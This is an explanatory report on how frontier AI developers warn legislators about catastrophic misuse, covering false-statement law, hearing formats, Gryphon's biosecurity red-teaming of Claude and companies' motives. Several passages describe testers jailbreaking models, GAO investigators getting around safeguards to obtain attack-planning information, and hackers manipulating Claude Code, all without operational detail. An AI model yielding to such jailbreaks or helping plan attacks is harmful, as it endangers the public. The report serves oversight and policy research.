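# AI companies' warnings to legislators about catastrophic misuse of their own models, and the risk studies they pay for

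## How AI companies tell legislators about dangerous capabilities

A few companies, usually taken to include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Policy writers call these companies frontier developers. Since 2023 some of them have told legislators that their own products could help people carry out attacks. They are describing catastrophic misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a model to cause mass casualties or comparable damage, chiefly through a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Hearings often mix this with the separate fear that AI systems will escape human control. A self-disclosure is a developer's report, voluntary or compelled, that its model can enable catastrophic misuse or may soon be able to.

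AI companies tell legislators about their own models' dangerous capabilities in several settings. A chief executive may testify under oath on camera, brief a few staff members in a secure room, or publish an essay for a general audience. These settings differ considerably in who can ask follow-up questions and what the executive risks by lying.

### Why the developer knows more

Any legislator can ask a chatbot how to make a weapon, but she learns very little if it refuses. The refusal may come from safeguards, the training and filters that a developer adds to block dangerous answers, and the model may still be able to answer without them. The developer can check because it has access to the model without safeguards. It also has the full results of its own tests, published or not, and records of what users have asked for.

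In 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators had to get around the safeguards first, and then obtained usable attack information from every platform in under 12 hours. But they also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble their plans, and GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance.

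Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, tested models for Anthropic and others in 2023. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) told senators about a test with more than a dozen questions, asked 10,000 times, on versions of the models that simulated their performance several months or a year earlier. The simulated older versions did significantly worse, so he expected the next generation to make fewer mistakes. No outsider could have run the test without the developers' cooperation.

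Legislators sometimes have no access to the model. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that Anthropic briefed House staff in April 2026, while it was withholding its Mythos Preview model from public release because the model could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws.

The gap is narrower for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because independent researchers can remove the safeguards and test the model without them. Developers also have no special insight into who wants to mount an attack or whether those people could do the laboratory work. Intelligence agencies and biologists are better placed to judge those questions.

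### The vocabulary of the warnings

In red-teaming, testers try to get a model to produce harmful output so they can find its weaknesses. Gryphon's staff, for example, wrote several dozen questions about the technical steps in making a biological weapon. They asked the model each question at least ten times because its answers can vary.

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with other sources, such as the internet alone. Measuring it requires a comparison group. The RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, worked with Gryphon on an experiment in which teams of similar experience planned a biological attack on paper, some with a model and some with only the internet. Casagrande reported a preliminary finding, based on few teams, that those with a model planned the operational side significantly better than the others and the scientific side about as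 well. He also acknowledged that red-teaming alone cannot establish uplift, because a model may give a correct and alarming answer that a search engine or a library would have given too.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in a developer's own safety policy, at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. For example, a company might commit to tighter security and stricter filters once a model can substantially help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon. When a company tells legislators that a model has "crossed" a threshold, how much they learn depends on how the company defined it.

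A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, capabilities and safeguards. It might compare the model's score on virology questions with that of human specialists, then describe the filters the company added. Legislators' staff can read the card and check a witness's testimony against it.

### What a false statement to Congress risks

The main American rule is section 1001 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the federal false-statements statute, which applies even to statements not made under oath. According to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024), the speaker must act knowingly and willfully, which includes deliberately ignoring the likelihood that a statement is false. The statement must also be material, meaning that it could naturally influence the body that hears it, whether or not it did. The usual maximum sentence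 is five years in prison, and courts have convicted corporations as well as individuals.

Section 1001, however, covers only some false statements to Congress. According to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual*, a 1996 amendment restored prosecutors' power to charge false statements to the legislature after a 1995 Supreme Court decision. That amendment, the U.S. Congress' *False Statements Accountability Act of 1996* (1996), limited the power to two areas. The first is administrative business, including any document that a law requires people to submit to Congress. The second is an "investigation or review" under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress. A falsehood that a company volunteers outside any such inquiry may therefore not be a crime under section 1001.

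A witness under oath commits perjury by willfully stating a material matter that he does not believe to be true. Any member of Congress may swear in a witness on a matter before either House, under provisions that the U.S. House of Representatives reprints for its committees. The maximum sentence is again five years, but the oath removes a doubt about whether the law covers the testimony. A hearing that senators hold to collect ideas for a bill is not obviously an "investigation or review", but the perjury statute applies wherever federal law authorises an oath.

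Contempt of Congress, by contrast, covers withholding testimony. A person summoned by either House commits a misdemeanour by failing to appear or by refusing to answer a pertinent question. The statute, as the House prints it, provides for one to twelve months in jail. Declining an invitation is not contempt, because the offence applies only to people who have been summoned.

Laws against false statements do little to police forecasts and selective disclosure, the two things one would most like to police when a company reports on itself. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified in 2023 about what models might do for bioweapons makers in two to three years, he was extrapolating, and a witness who sincerely believes a forecast commits no crime if it turns out to be wrong. To prove concealment under section 1001, a prosecutor must show that the speaker had a legal duty to disclose,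 according to the Congressional Research Service. A company that volunteers its most striking test result and leaves out a duller one may well have had no such duty.

### The channels, from sworn testimony to open letters

Sworn public testimony is the strictest channel. Legislators, reporters and rival experts all hear it, members can question the witness immediately, and anyone can later compare the printed transcript with events. A witness who knowingly lies can be prosecuted for perjury or under section 1001. Committees differ in their use of the oath. In *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript of the hearing at which Amodei spoke, the chair swears in the witnesses as a "custom" of that committee.

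A company called to testify can often choose its witness, and with the witness it chooses what the witness knows. On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta under oath. Anthropic sent the head of its Frontier Red Team, and OpenAI sent its head of policy development and operations, Morgan Dwyer. Council members asked her about researchers whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for sharing information about rogue AI agents. Dwyer replied, according to Dugan, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, that she had not been involved in the decision and did not know whether that was the reason. Such an answer can be perfectly true and leave the questioners where they started. (Section 1001 concerns federal business, so a lie to a city council would normally be a matter for state law.)

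Legislators can also take sworn testimony in closed sessions. On 1 December 2026, two House committees questioned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, for nearly 12 hours about chip exports. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) describes an oath, a closed session and a promise to release the transcript. One committee chair complained that the answers he heard most often were "I do not recall" and "I don't know". The same format would work just as well for questioning a model developer.

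Witnesses usually submit a written statement with their testimony, which can cover more than they have time to say, and the committee prints it with the record. In 2023, Amodei's written statement covered three categories of risk, from bias to models that might threaten humanity, while his spoken remarks concentrated on misuse. After a hearing, members may send further questions, and the witness's written replies, known as answers for the record, are usually public too. Lawyers can vet every line of these replies, and members can't interrupt as they can at a hearing. A false reply can lead to prosecution under section 1001 if it is part of a committee's inquiry.

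In August 2026, a group of House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions about a recent security incident, with a deadline of 24 August. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that members of the minority party can neither convene a hearing nor issue a subpoena. The Democrats therefore could not compel OpenAI to answer. Because the letter came from individual members rather than a committee, a prosecutor would also have trouble bringing a case over a false reply under the false-statements statute. Senators of both parties sent the company separate written questions in September (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

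Invited forums are even less formal. In late 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held a series of closed discussions on AI with company executives, academics and campaigners. Casagrande wrote his statement for the one on "doomsday scenarios". The public could read the written statements but not hear the discussion, so outsiders cannot know which claims anyone challenged. Because no committee was conducting an inquiry, it is again unclear whether section 1001 applies.

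Private briefings reach the fewest people. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave House Homeland Security Committee staff a classified briefing on their new cyber-capable models, which the public knows about through a committee aide's summary to Axios. There is a good reason for secrecy, since a convincing demonstration of an attack also shows how to carry one out. Staff with security clearances can ask whatever they like, but they hear from one company at a time, without an independent expert present who might spot a weak inference.

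The legal risk of making a false statement to legislators depends on the kind of meeting. In a formal deposition before committee staff, a false statement can lead to charges under section 1001 or for obstruction, and for perjury if the witness was sworn, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Depositions in Congressional Investigations*. The aide called the April briefings "proactive engagement", which doesn't sound like an investigation, though a prosecutor might argue that they were part of a committee review. That argument is harder to make about a conversation with one lawmaker. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*, reported that such a meeting was upcoming that July between OpenAI's chief executive and Senator Mark Warner.

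Anyone can read an open letter or public essay, and rivals and critics can answer it in print, but no legislator can make the writer reply to a question. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reported that on 30 November 2026 Amodei published an essay urging Congress to let the government temporarily halt dangerous AI development, and that hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published one calling for limits on how capable AI becomes. Because such essays are not written under oath or for a committee inquiry, the laws against perjury and false statements to the government (section 1001) probably don't apply. Unless other law on corporate statements does, the writer mainly risks their reputation.

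A legislature with subpoena power can choose when to question an unwilling company, in public or in private, and the threat of a subpoena is often enough. The speaker of the New York City Council said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own adversary' in NYC hearing* (2026). SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, received a subpoena and still did not attend the hearing, according to RTTNews' *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026). A week earlier, Altman had declined a nonbinding invitation to a Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents, its chairman told Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

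The majority party in Congress controls the power to subpoena, and Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) collects their promises of subpoenas and oversight of AI companies. From January, the members who could only write letters in August will be able to back them with subpoenas.

A law can require companies to disclose information without a hearing. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to a state office. Legislators can read what a company publishes, but publication gives them no chance to question the company, and the penalties for false statements depend on the law. If Congress required companies to report to it under a similar law, section 1001, the federal false-statements law, would expressly cover those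 reports.

### A comparison: evidence to a UK select committee

Select committees of the House of Commons also take written and oral evidence, almost always in public, and MPs can question witnesses freely. Knowingly misleading a committee is a contempt whether or not the witness is under oath, according to the House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022), so on paper the British rule is wider than the American one. Committees may also put witnesses under oath, and those who give false evidence under oath can face up to seven years in prison under the Perjury Act 1911 (New Statesman, 2022).

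In practice, committees rarely use the oath and the penalties are weak, so an AI developer's executive who misled MPs would have more reason to fear bad press than prosecution. Evans (2021), a former Commons clerk, recounts in *Will they come when you do call for them?* how the House found in 2016 that two witnesses from the newspaper publisher News International had deliberately misled a committee about phone-hacking, and admonished them. Nobody had ever invoked the perjury offence, and Evans doubted that it could work, because the Bill of Rights of 1689 bars courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament.

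### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- 25 July 2023: Amodei warns a Senate subcommittee, under oath, about the misuse of biology.
- 6 December 2023: Casagrande submits his statement to a closed Senate AI forum.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, a disclosure law for frontier developers.
- April 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic give House committee staff classified briefings on cyber-capable models.
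- 10 August 2026: House Democrats ask to hear AI chief executives under oath.
- 30 September 2026: A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on AI agent attacks without Altman.
- 5 October 2026: Four frontier developers testify under oath to the New York City Council.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress.
- 18 November 2026: GAO releases its covert tests of four AI platforms.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei, and then Altman and Brockman, publish essays urging limits on AI.

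## The 2023 Senate testimony on biological weapons and the study behind it

On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI models might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. He based the warning on a study Anthropic had commissioned, which he described in a few sentences without naming the firm that worked on it. Most of what outsiders know about the study comes from a post Anthropic published the next day and the statement Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific wrote for Senator Schumer's closed forum in December.

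### How Gryphon tested the models

According to Casagrande, Gryphon began working with model developers in February 2023, and Anthropic was the first to ask it for red-teaming. Anthropic hired the firm to spend more than 150 hours on its chatbot, Claude, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023). None of these accounts gives the fee.

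Gryphon's staff, who had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology, wrote the several dozen questions as a rubric, a fixed list that testers can also put to the next model to compare results. The questions covered the whole technical path to a weapon and concentrated on points where an attacker would probably lack knowledge. The staff asked each question at least ten times, and Casagrande reported that the models answered almost all of them accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always.

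"At least sometimes" is a lenient standard. If a model answers a question correctly on one try in ten, ten tries will produce at least one correct answer about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so a model can meet the standard on most questions while getting most of its answers wrong. This might not matter to a specialist, who can keep asking until she recognises a good answer, but a novice wouldn't know which of the ten answers to believe.

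Errors also accumulate. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), posted after the hearing, explains that causing harm often requires stringing together many accurate pieces of information. If someone needs ten correct answers, and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance of getting all ten is about 35%. At 50% per answer, it is about one in a thousand. We would therefore learn a great deal about the danger from Gryphon's actual success rates, but Casagrande's statement doesn't include them.

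To find out whether the models were improving, Gryphon put more than a dozen questions to the simulated older versions 10,000 times. Ten tries per question are too few for this purpose, because chance alone could easily produce five correct answers from one version and three from another. With 10,000 tries per question, the margin of error on a success rate is about one percentage point. (If 10,000 was the total for all the questions, which the wording allows, the margin is still only about four points.)

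So the finding that the older versions did significantly worse is probably not a fluke. But a "significant" improvement can be small, and Casagrande didn't say how large it was or how the developers had simulated the older models. He still drew a strong conclusion from it, writing that Gryphon would probably have judged the risk low a year earlier, and that a year later, models that could truly aid misuse might already be available.

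The testers used Claude through a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that Anthropic ran on its public version, and they learned to "jailbreak" the model, which means getting it to answer requests it would normally refuse. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but the results are better evidence of what someone could get from a stolen model, or by evading the safeguards, than of what an ordinary user could get.

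Anthropic said the experts worked for more than 150 hours over six months. If that is the total for everyone involved, it is about four weeks of full-time work for one person. Nobody has published the number of experts.

### The finding and the forecast

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) reported a fairly modest finding. He wrote that some steps in making a biological weapon require specialised knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and that AI systems at the time could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". This matches the other two accounts. According to Anthropic's post, the models produced expert-level knowledge rarely in most of the areas studied and frequently in others. As far as outsiders can tell, Amodei reported the result fairly.

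Amodei wrote that "a straightforward extrapolation" suggested a substantial risk that AI systems would fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years. When Senator Josh Hawley later asked the witnesses what Congress should do, Amodei said he would target 2025 and 2026 for the biological risks, with "maybe even some chance of 2024".

In his written testimony, he based his extrapolation on the power of AI systems, which he estimated by multiplying three quantities: the number of chips used in training, their speed, and the efficiency of the training algorithms. He wrote that the number of chips grew two to five times a year, speed doubled every one to two years, and efficiency roughly doubled every year. Together, these figures imply growth of about six to twenty times a year. Over his forecast period, the total growth would be between about 30-fold (two years at the slow rate) and 8,000-fold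 (three years at the fast rate).

This large growth is in what goes into a model, and Amodei gave the senators no way to convert it into correct answers on Gryphon's questions. Gryphon's comparison with older versions showed that answers had been improving, which is some evidence for the forecast. But the comparison can't show when a model that fills in some of the steps will fill in all of them, since the last few may be much harder than the rest.

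Having all the information does not necessarily enable someone to make a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, told Semafor that AI cannot replicate the hands-on skill acquired in a laboratory. In her view, Amodei's "missing pieces" left out one of the main obstacles.

### The missing clause

In his written testimony, Amodei forecast that the risk would arise "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". Both the official record and Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, show that he left this clause out when he spoke. He had written that more people could gain the "technical capability" to conduct a large-scale attack, but aloud he spoke of AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks".

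Amodei may have left out the clause innocently, since witnesses have only a few minutes to speak and he mentioned soon afterwards that Anthropic had put mitigations in its own models. But the clause changes what would count against the forecast. If developers install guardrails and no attack follows, the written forecast would not be refuted, because its condition was never met. It would be hard to refute unless somebody tested a model without its guardrails. The spoken forecast sounds like a prediction of what would actually happen, and listeners could reasonably expect to check it in 2026.

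Some press coverage dropped more of the caution. Amodei had spoken of a "substantial risk", but The Washington Times (2023) reported a warning from Anthropic that new AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons". Bloomberg News' *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) stayed closer to his words and described the misuse as a possibility.

### The offer of private briefings

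Amodei acknowledged in writing that he was describing the findings "at a very coarse level of detail", and he offered a fuller private briefing to any interested senator. He added that Anthropic had already briefed government officials and private research institutes, which he did not name, and that all of them had found the results disquieting.

He had good reason to withhold the questions and answers, because they might have helped an attacker. It is less clear why publishing the number of questions or testers, the success rates or the contractor's name would have been dangerous. Casagrande disclosed some of these details in December, apparently without harm. On the day of the hearing, however, the public had the reactions of unnamed officials instead of the figures.

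Private briefings can also be more vivid than testimony. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that Casagrande once took a box of test tubes to a meeting with White House officials to show them what a chatbot had taught its user to assemble. This appears to be the demonstration that, according to the MIT Media Lab, the biologist Kevin Esvelt prepared in 2023 with ChatGPT's help. If so, it was not part of the study of Claude.

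### What Amodei asked for

Amodei asked Congress to secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the trained models on companies' servers, and to hold companies such as Anthropic to strict cybersecurity standards. He also asked for a testing and auditing regime that would require developers to test new models during training and allow them to release only those that passed. Finally, he asked Congress to fund research on testing. He suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, as overseer, and the proposed National AI Research Resource as a way to fund research with no corporate ties.

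The study most strongly supports mandatory testing. If the next model may have a dangerous ability that the current one lacks, someone should test it before release. Amodei admitted that strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", but wrote that this might be necessary.

The supply-chain request also rests on claims that Gryphon could not establish by questioning a chatbot, such as that hostile states would otherwise obtain the chips or steal the models. Hawley followed up on this request at the hearing by asking whether Congress should restrict components made in China. Amodei replied that he did not have "a huge amount of knowledge" on that issue.

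He argued for funding research on the grounds that the science of testing AI systems "is in its infancy". That seems right, but it applies to the biology study too. Later in the hearing he said that researchers can believe a test is reliable and find out afterwards that it wasn't.

### How the senators responded

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had read the written statements in advance. In his opening remarks, before the witnesses took the oath, he told them that they had provided "objective, fact-based views" of the dangers. He said "a number of" them had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and added that the dangers might arrive sooner.

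The other two witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, were computer scientists. No biologist or biosecurity specialist testified, so nobody on the panel was well placed to dispute the biology. The discussion also repeatedly moved from misuse to AI that acts by itself. Blumenthal spoke of a "superhuman" system that could develop a pandemic virus on its own, and said the witnesses all seemed to think such systems were perhaps a couple of years away. Bengio answered that it might take a few years or a couple of decades.

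Some senators were suspicious of the industry. Hawley began by asking about Google's stake in Anthropic. Amodei guessed that it was a low double-digit percentage, and agreed that press reports of a $300 million investment for at least 10% sounded "broadly correct". He added that Google controlled no board seats. Hawley asked why nobody had publicised the deal when it happened, and whether Google planned to build Claude into its search engine. He worried that large companies would use AI to hold people's attention and sell them things. He did not ask whether Anthropic or its investor might profit from the rules Amodei was proposing.

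Blumenthal warned of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. He said agencies often "become captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate", and he proposed letting private citizens sue as a safeguard. Both men had conflicts of interest in mind, but neither connected them with the study.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, no senator asked during the more than two-hour hearing how the experts had tested the models, how many questions or testers there had been, or who had paid for the work, and nobody mentioned Gryphon.

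Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal recalled Amodei telling him how Anthropic tested its model with biosecurity experts, and contrasted this with another company that had apparently used graduate students. He asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise, and said the key in biology had been "to have world experts and to zero in on a few things".

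That answer deserved a follow-up question about why the experts concentrated on those areas. It was a good choice if those were the steps that matter most to an attacker, but if they were the areas where the model did best, the results would look more alarming than results from a representative set of questions. Amodei had also compared AI testing to the early days of flying, and Blumenthal took up the comparison and moved on to military aircraft.

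Senators could still have asked in writing, since Blumenthal kept the record open for two weeks. Neither the printed record nor the Senate Judiciary Committee's page for the hearing lists any written questions or answers. The subcommittee's records do sometimes include such exchanges. *Senate Hearing 118-037*, the record of its previous AI hearing, lists witnesses' replies to questions from several senators, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of a hearing that September also contains written replies. Blumenthal may have learned about the method in his private conversation with Amodei, and other senators may have accepted the offer of a briefing, but the public record doesn't show either.

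Amodei had written that he most wanted to draw the subcommittee's attention to the medium-term risks, above all biology. The senators' own accounts of the hearing suggest that he had limited success. Both left out the biology study. Blumenthal's summary covered topics including elections, rogue AI, incident reporting and open-source models (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*), and Hawley's covered Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and the offshoring of jobs (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023)).

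### What the study could not show without a comparison group

The most useful step would have been to compare the model's answers with what similar people could find using only the internet. Suppose a model answers one of Gryphon's questions correctly 90% of the time. If people without the model find the answer 85% of the time, the model hardly helps, but if they find it 20% of the time, it helps a great deal. Gryphon would have recorded 90% in both cases, and asking the model another 10,000 times would not have shown which case was true.

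Casagrande acknowledged this limit of red-teaming. He also wrote that the study alone could not determine whether the knowledge was "enabling by itself", that is, whether someone who had it could do any more than before. He called the lack of sufficiently large comparisons "a major shortcoming of our work so far". He thought such comparisons would settle whether AI lowers the barriers to misuse more than ordinary information technology does, and would show which kinds of help matter most, so that developers would know what to block.

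Amodei's testimony contained a partial answer. He said that the difficult steps required knowledge beyond Google and textbooks, and if that is true, a model that fills them in does something a search engine can't. But the experts were probably relying on their own judgement about what a determined searcher would fail to find. That judgement may well have been good, but the researchers could have tested it by giving a comparison group only the internet and watching how far they got.

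The day after the hearing, Anthropic wrote that, without mitigations, models could speed up a bad actor's work relative to internet access alone and make some otherwise impossible tasks possible. It described both effects as "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". The company had estimated their size rather than measured it, since the same document listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run.

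It was still the most informative sentence Anthropic published about the present danger, and Amodei had said nothing as plain to the senators. He had told them that the models showed early signs of danger and that the threat to national security was grave. A senator could have believed both statements without realising that the company thought the current effect was probably small. When Semafor reported on the study in November, Anthropic declined to comment further on the findings.

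RAND's small experiment, which Casagrande previewed in December, did have a comparison group, and Anthropic later ran its own controlled studies. Anthropic reported that in one of them, novices with a model did somewhat better than those without, but even the best plan from a participant with a model contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

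## What a company gains and loses by warning legislators

At the 2023 hearing, Senator Hawley asked who owned a stake in Anthropic, but nobody asked what Anthropic might gain from its own warning. Critics have since asked that question, and some accuse AI companies of wanting rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Others think the warnings are advertisements, or that they distract from harm AI already causes.

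A selfish motive doesn't make a claim about biology false. Motives are still worth separating, because different motives predict differences in which laws a company will support, whom it will warn, and what it will do when a warning costs it money. A company of several thousand people almost certainly has several motives at once.

### Sincere concern

The simplest explanation for these warnings is that executives believe them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he began working on AI's risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed. His theory was that the danger depends on how developers build AI, so a careful company near the front of the industry could draw the others towards better habits, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". The plan includes publishing detailed analyses of the risks to help society supervise the industry.

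If this is the motive, a company should give the same warning to people who would rather not hear it, such as investors. It should also support rules that bind it, and sometimes give up money. Anthropic has done all three to some extent.

The obvious objection to Anthropic's warnings is that the company keeps building the technology it warns about. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Most people who believed that of their own product would stop making it. Amodei replies that stopping would let authoritarian states build AI first, that careful developers can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that a safety-minded company racing for the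 lead makes everyone else race too, and that the safety standard it sets is still far too low. This is a serious criticism of Amodei's judgement, but it doesn't show that he is dishonest.

A sincere warning can also be self-interested, because people find it easy to believe things that benefit them. The people who run a company founded on worries about AI are also not a random sample of experts, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it seems.

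### Rules that burden rivals

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. Suppose a testing requirement adds $1 to a large developer's cost per unit sold and $3 to its smaller rivals' costs. If the rivals' costs set the market price, the price rises by nearly $3, and the large developer earns almost $2 more per unit after paying for the tests. This can work even if the rivals stay in business, and the large developer doesn't have to take losses first, as it would if it tried to bankrupt them by cutting prices.

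Fixed costs burden small companies more than large ones. A hypothetical $50 million testing programme would take about 0.14% of the $35 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for the year to September 2026, but the entire budget of many start-ups.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) describes how Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, while bootleggers benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists supplied a respectable argument that the bootleggers could not have made themselves. Both kinds of motive can exist within an AI company, where researchers may fear a pandemic and investors may want fewer competitors. But the fact that someone would profit from an AI law doesn't settle whether the danger is real, just as the bootleggers' profits didn't settle whether drinking on Sundays was harmful.

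David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the best-known version of the charge in October 2025, after Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of what AI systems were becoming. Sacks responded on X that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed the company for a rush of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied publicly a week later that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He added that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

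This is a good answer for most start-ups, since they buy models rather than train them. It is weaker for a young company that trains a competing model, which would come under the law at about the point where it became a threat to Anthropic. Still, a firm with $500 million in revenue can afford the paperwork that SB 53 requires, so the law would be a weak way to keep out rivals, if that was Anthropic's aim.

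The law Amodei proposed on 30 November 2026 would cost companies much more. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises its five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before general release, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
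- Government agencies, or third parties they authorise, would test and audit models, and authorities could block those that posed unacceptable risks.
- Independent evaluators would get access close to an employee's.
- A company would have to wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
- Authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards did not match its capabilities.

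Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected the same day. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his argument that rules aimed at laboratories with many lawyers let those laboratories write the rules and "close the club behind them". He added that Amodei said much about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. I think his second complaint is the better one, because developers would have a strong reason to befriend an agency that can block their models.

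According to Mynavi News, Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in many areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even when they comply. A company trying to capture its regulator would probably ask for the opposite, a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and protection from lawsuits for firms that follow the rules.

The waiting period is also an odd request from a company seeking a monopoly. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reads the company's share prospectus as saying that its core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to rivals if this fails. Amodei is asking Congress to restrict work that his investors are funding. But the restriction would also bind his competitors, and it would appeal most to a company that expects them to overtake it. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since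 mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker, and thezvi thought that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI over the summer.

These exchanges mostly leave out another kind of capture. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what capture would look like in the United States. The experts worried chiefly about regulation that was absent, weak or too focused on some goals over others. Fifteen of the 17 named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, 13 named advocacy and nine named information management. These are counts of opinions, so they can't show how often any channel works. But the experts' answers widen the charge of capture, since a company can capture policy by persuading legislators to do nothing or by choosing which danger they spend their time on.

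### Restrictions on open-weight models

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had manipulated Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations. Senator Chris Murphy responded on X that AI would destroy us unless Congress made regulation a priority immediately. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He said these people were using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence.

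The commercial motive LeCun had in mind has since grown stronger. Anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its maker, which holds down what Anthropic can charge. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute, that open models trail closed ones by only about four months. It also reports that open models processed more than half the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August 2026, up from 13% in April, although Anthropic still collected nearly two-thirds of the spending there. Wilcox (2026) argues in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* that the same motive makes open-weight AI Anthropic's "worst nightmare".

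Anthropic wouldn't need to ask for a ban on open-weight models to see them restricted. The five principles, as Mynavi News summarises them, contain no special rule for such models. But if regulators can block a powerful model that lacks adequate safeguards against misuse, and they expect those safeguards to be filters and monitoring, open-weight developers will have trouble complying, because users can remove the filters and run the model unmonitored. A neutral rule could therefore remove the strongest open models from the market. This might be the right policy, since a dangerous open model can't be withdrawn once it is released, but it would also be very profitable for companies that sell closed models.

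The espionage report is poor evidence for LeCun's theory. The hackers used a closed model from Anthropic, which had to admit that its own safeguards had failed. A company inventing a scare about open models would presumably have said the hackers used one. A cynic could reply that the report also let Anthropic show that it could detect the hackers and cut them off. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta had built its AI strategy around releasing open-weight models. Their companies' interests don't prove either LeCun or Amodei wrong, but neither man should be treated as neutral.

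### Advertising a model's power

When a company says its product is too dangerous to release, it also implies that the product works. Critics made this point about OpenAI as early as 2019, when it temporarily withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator that now looks harmless. If advertising is the motive, we would expect companies to warn most loudly about abilities that customers would pay for, and to be vaguer about what their models can't do.

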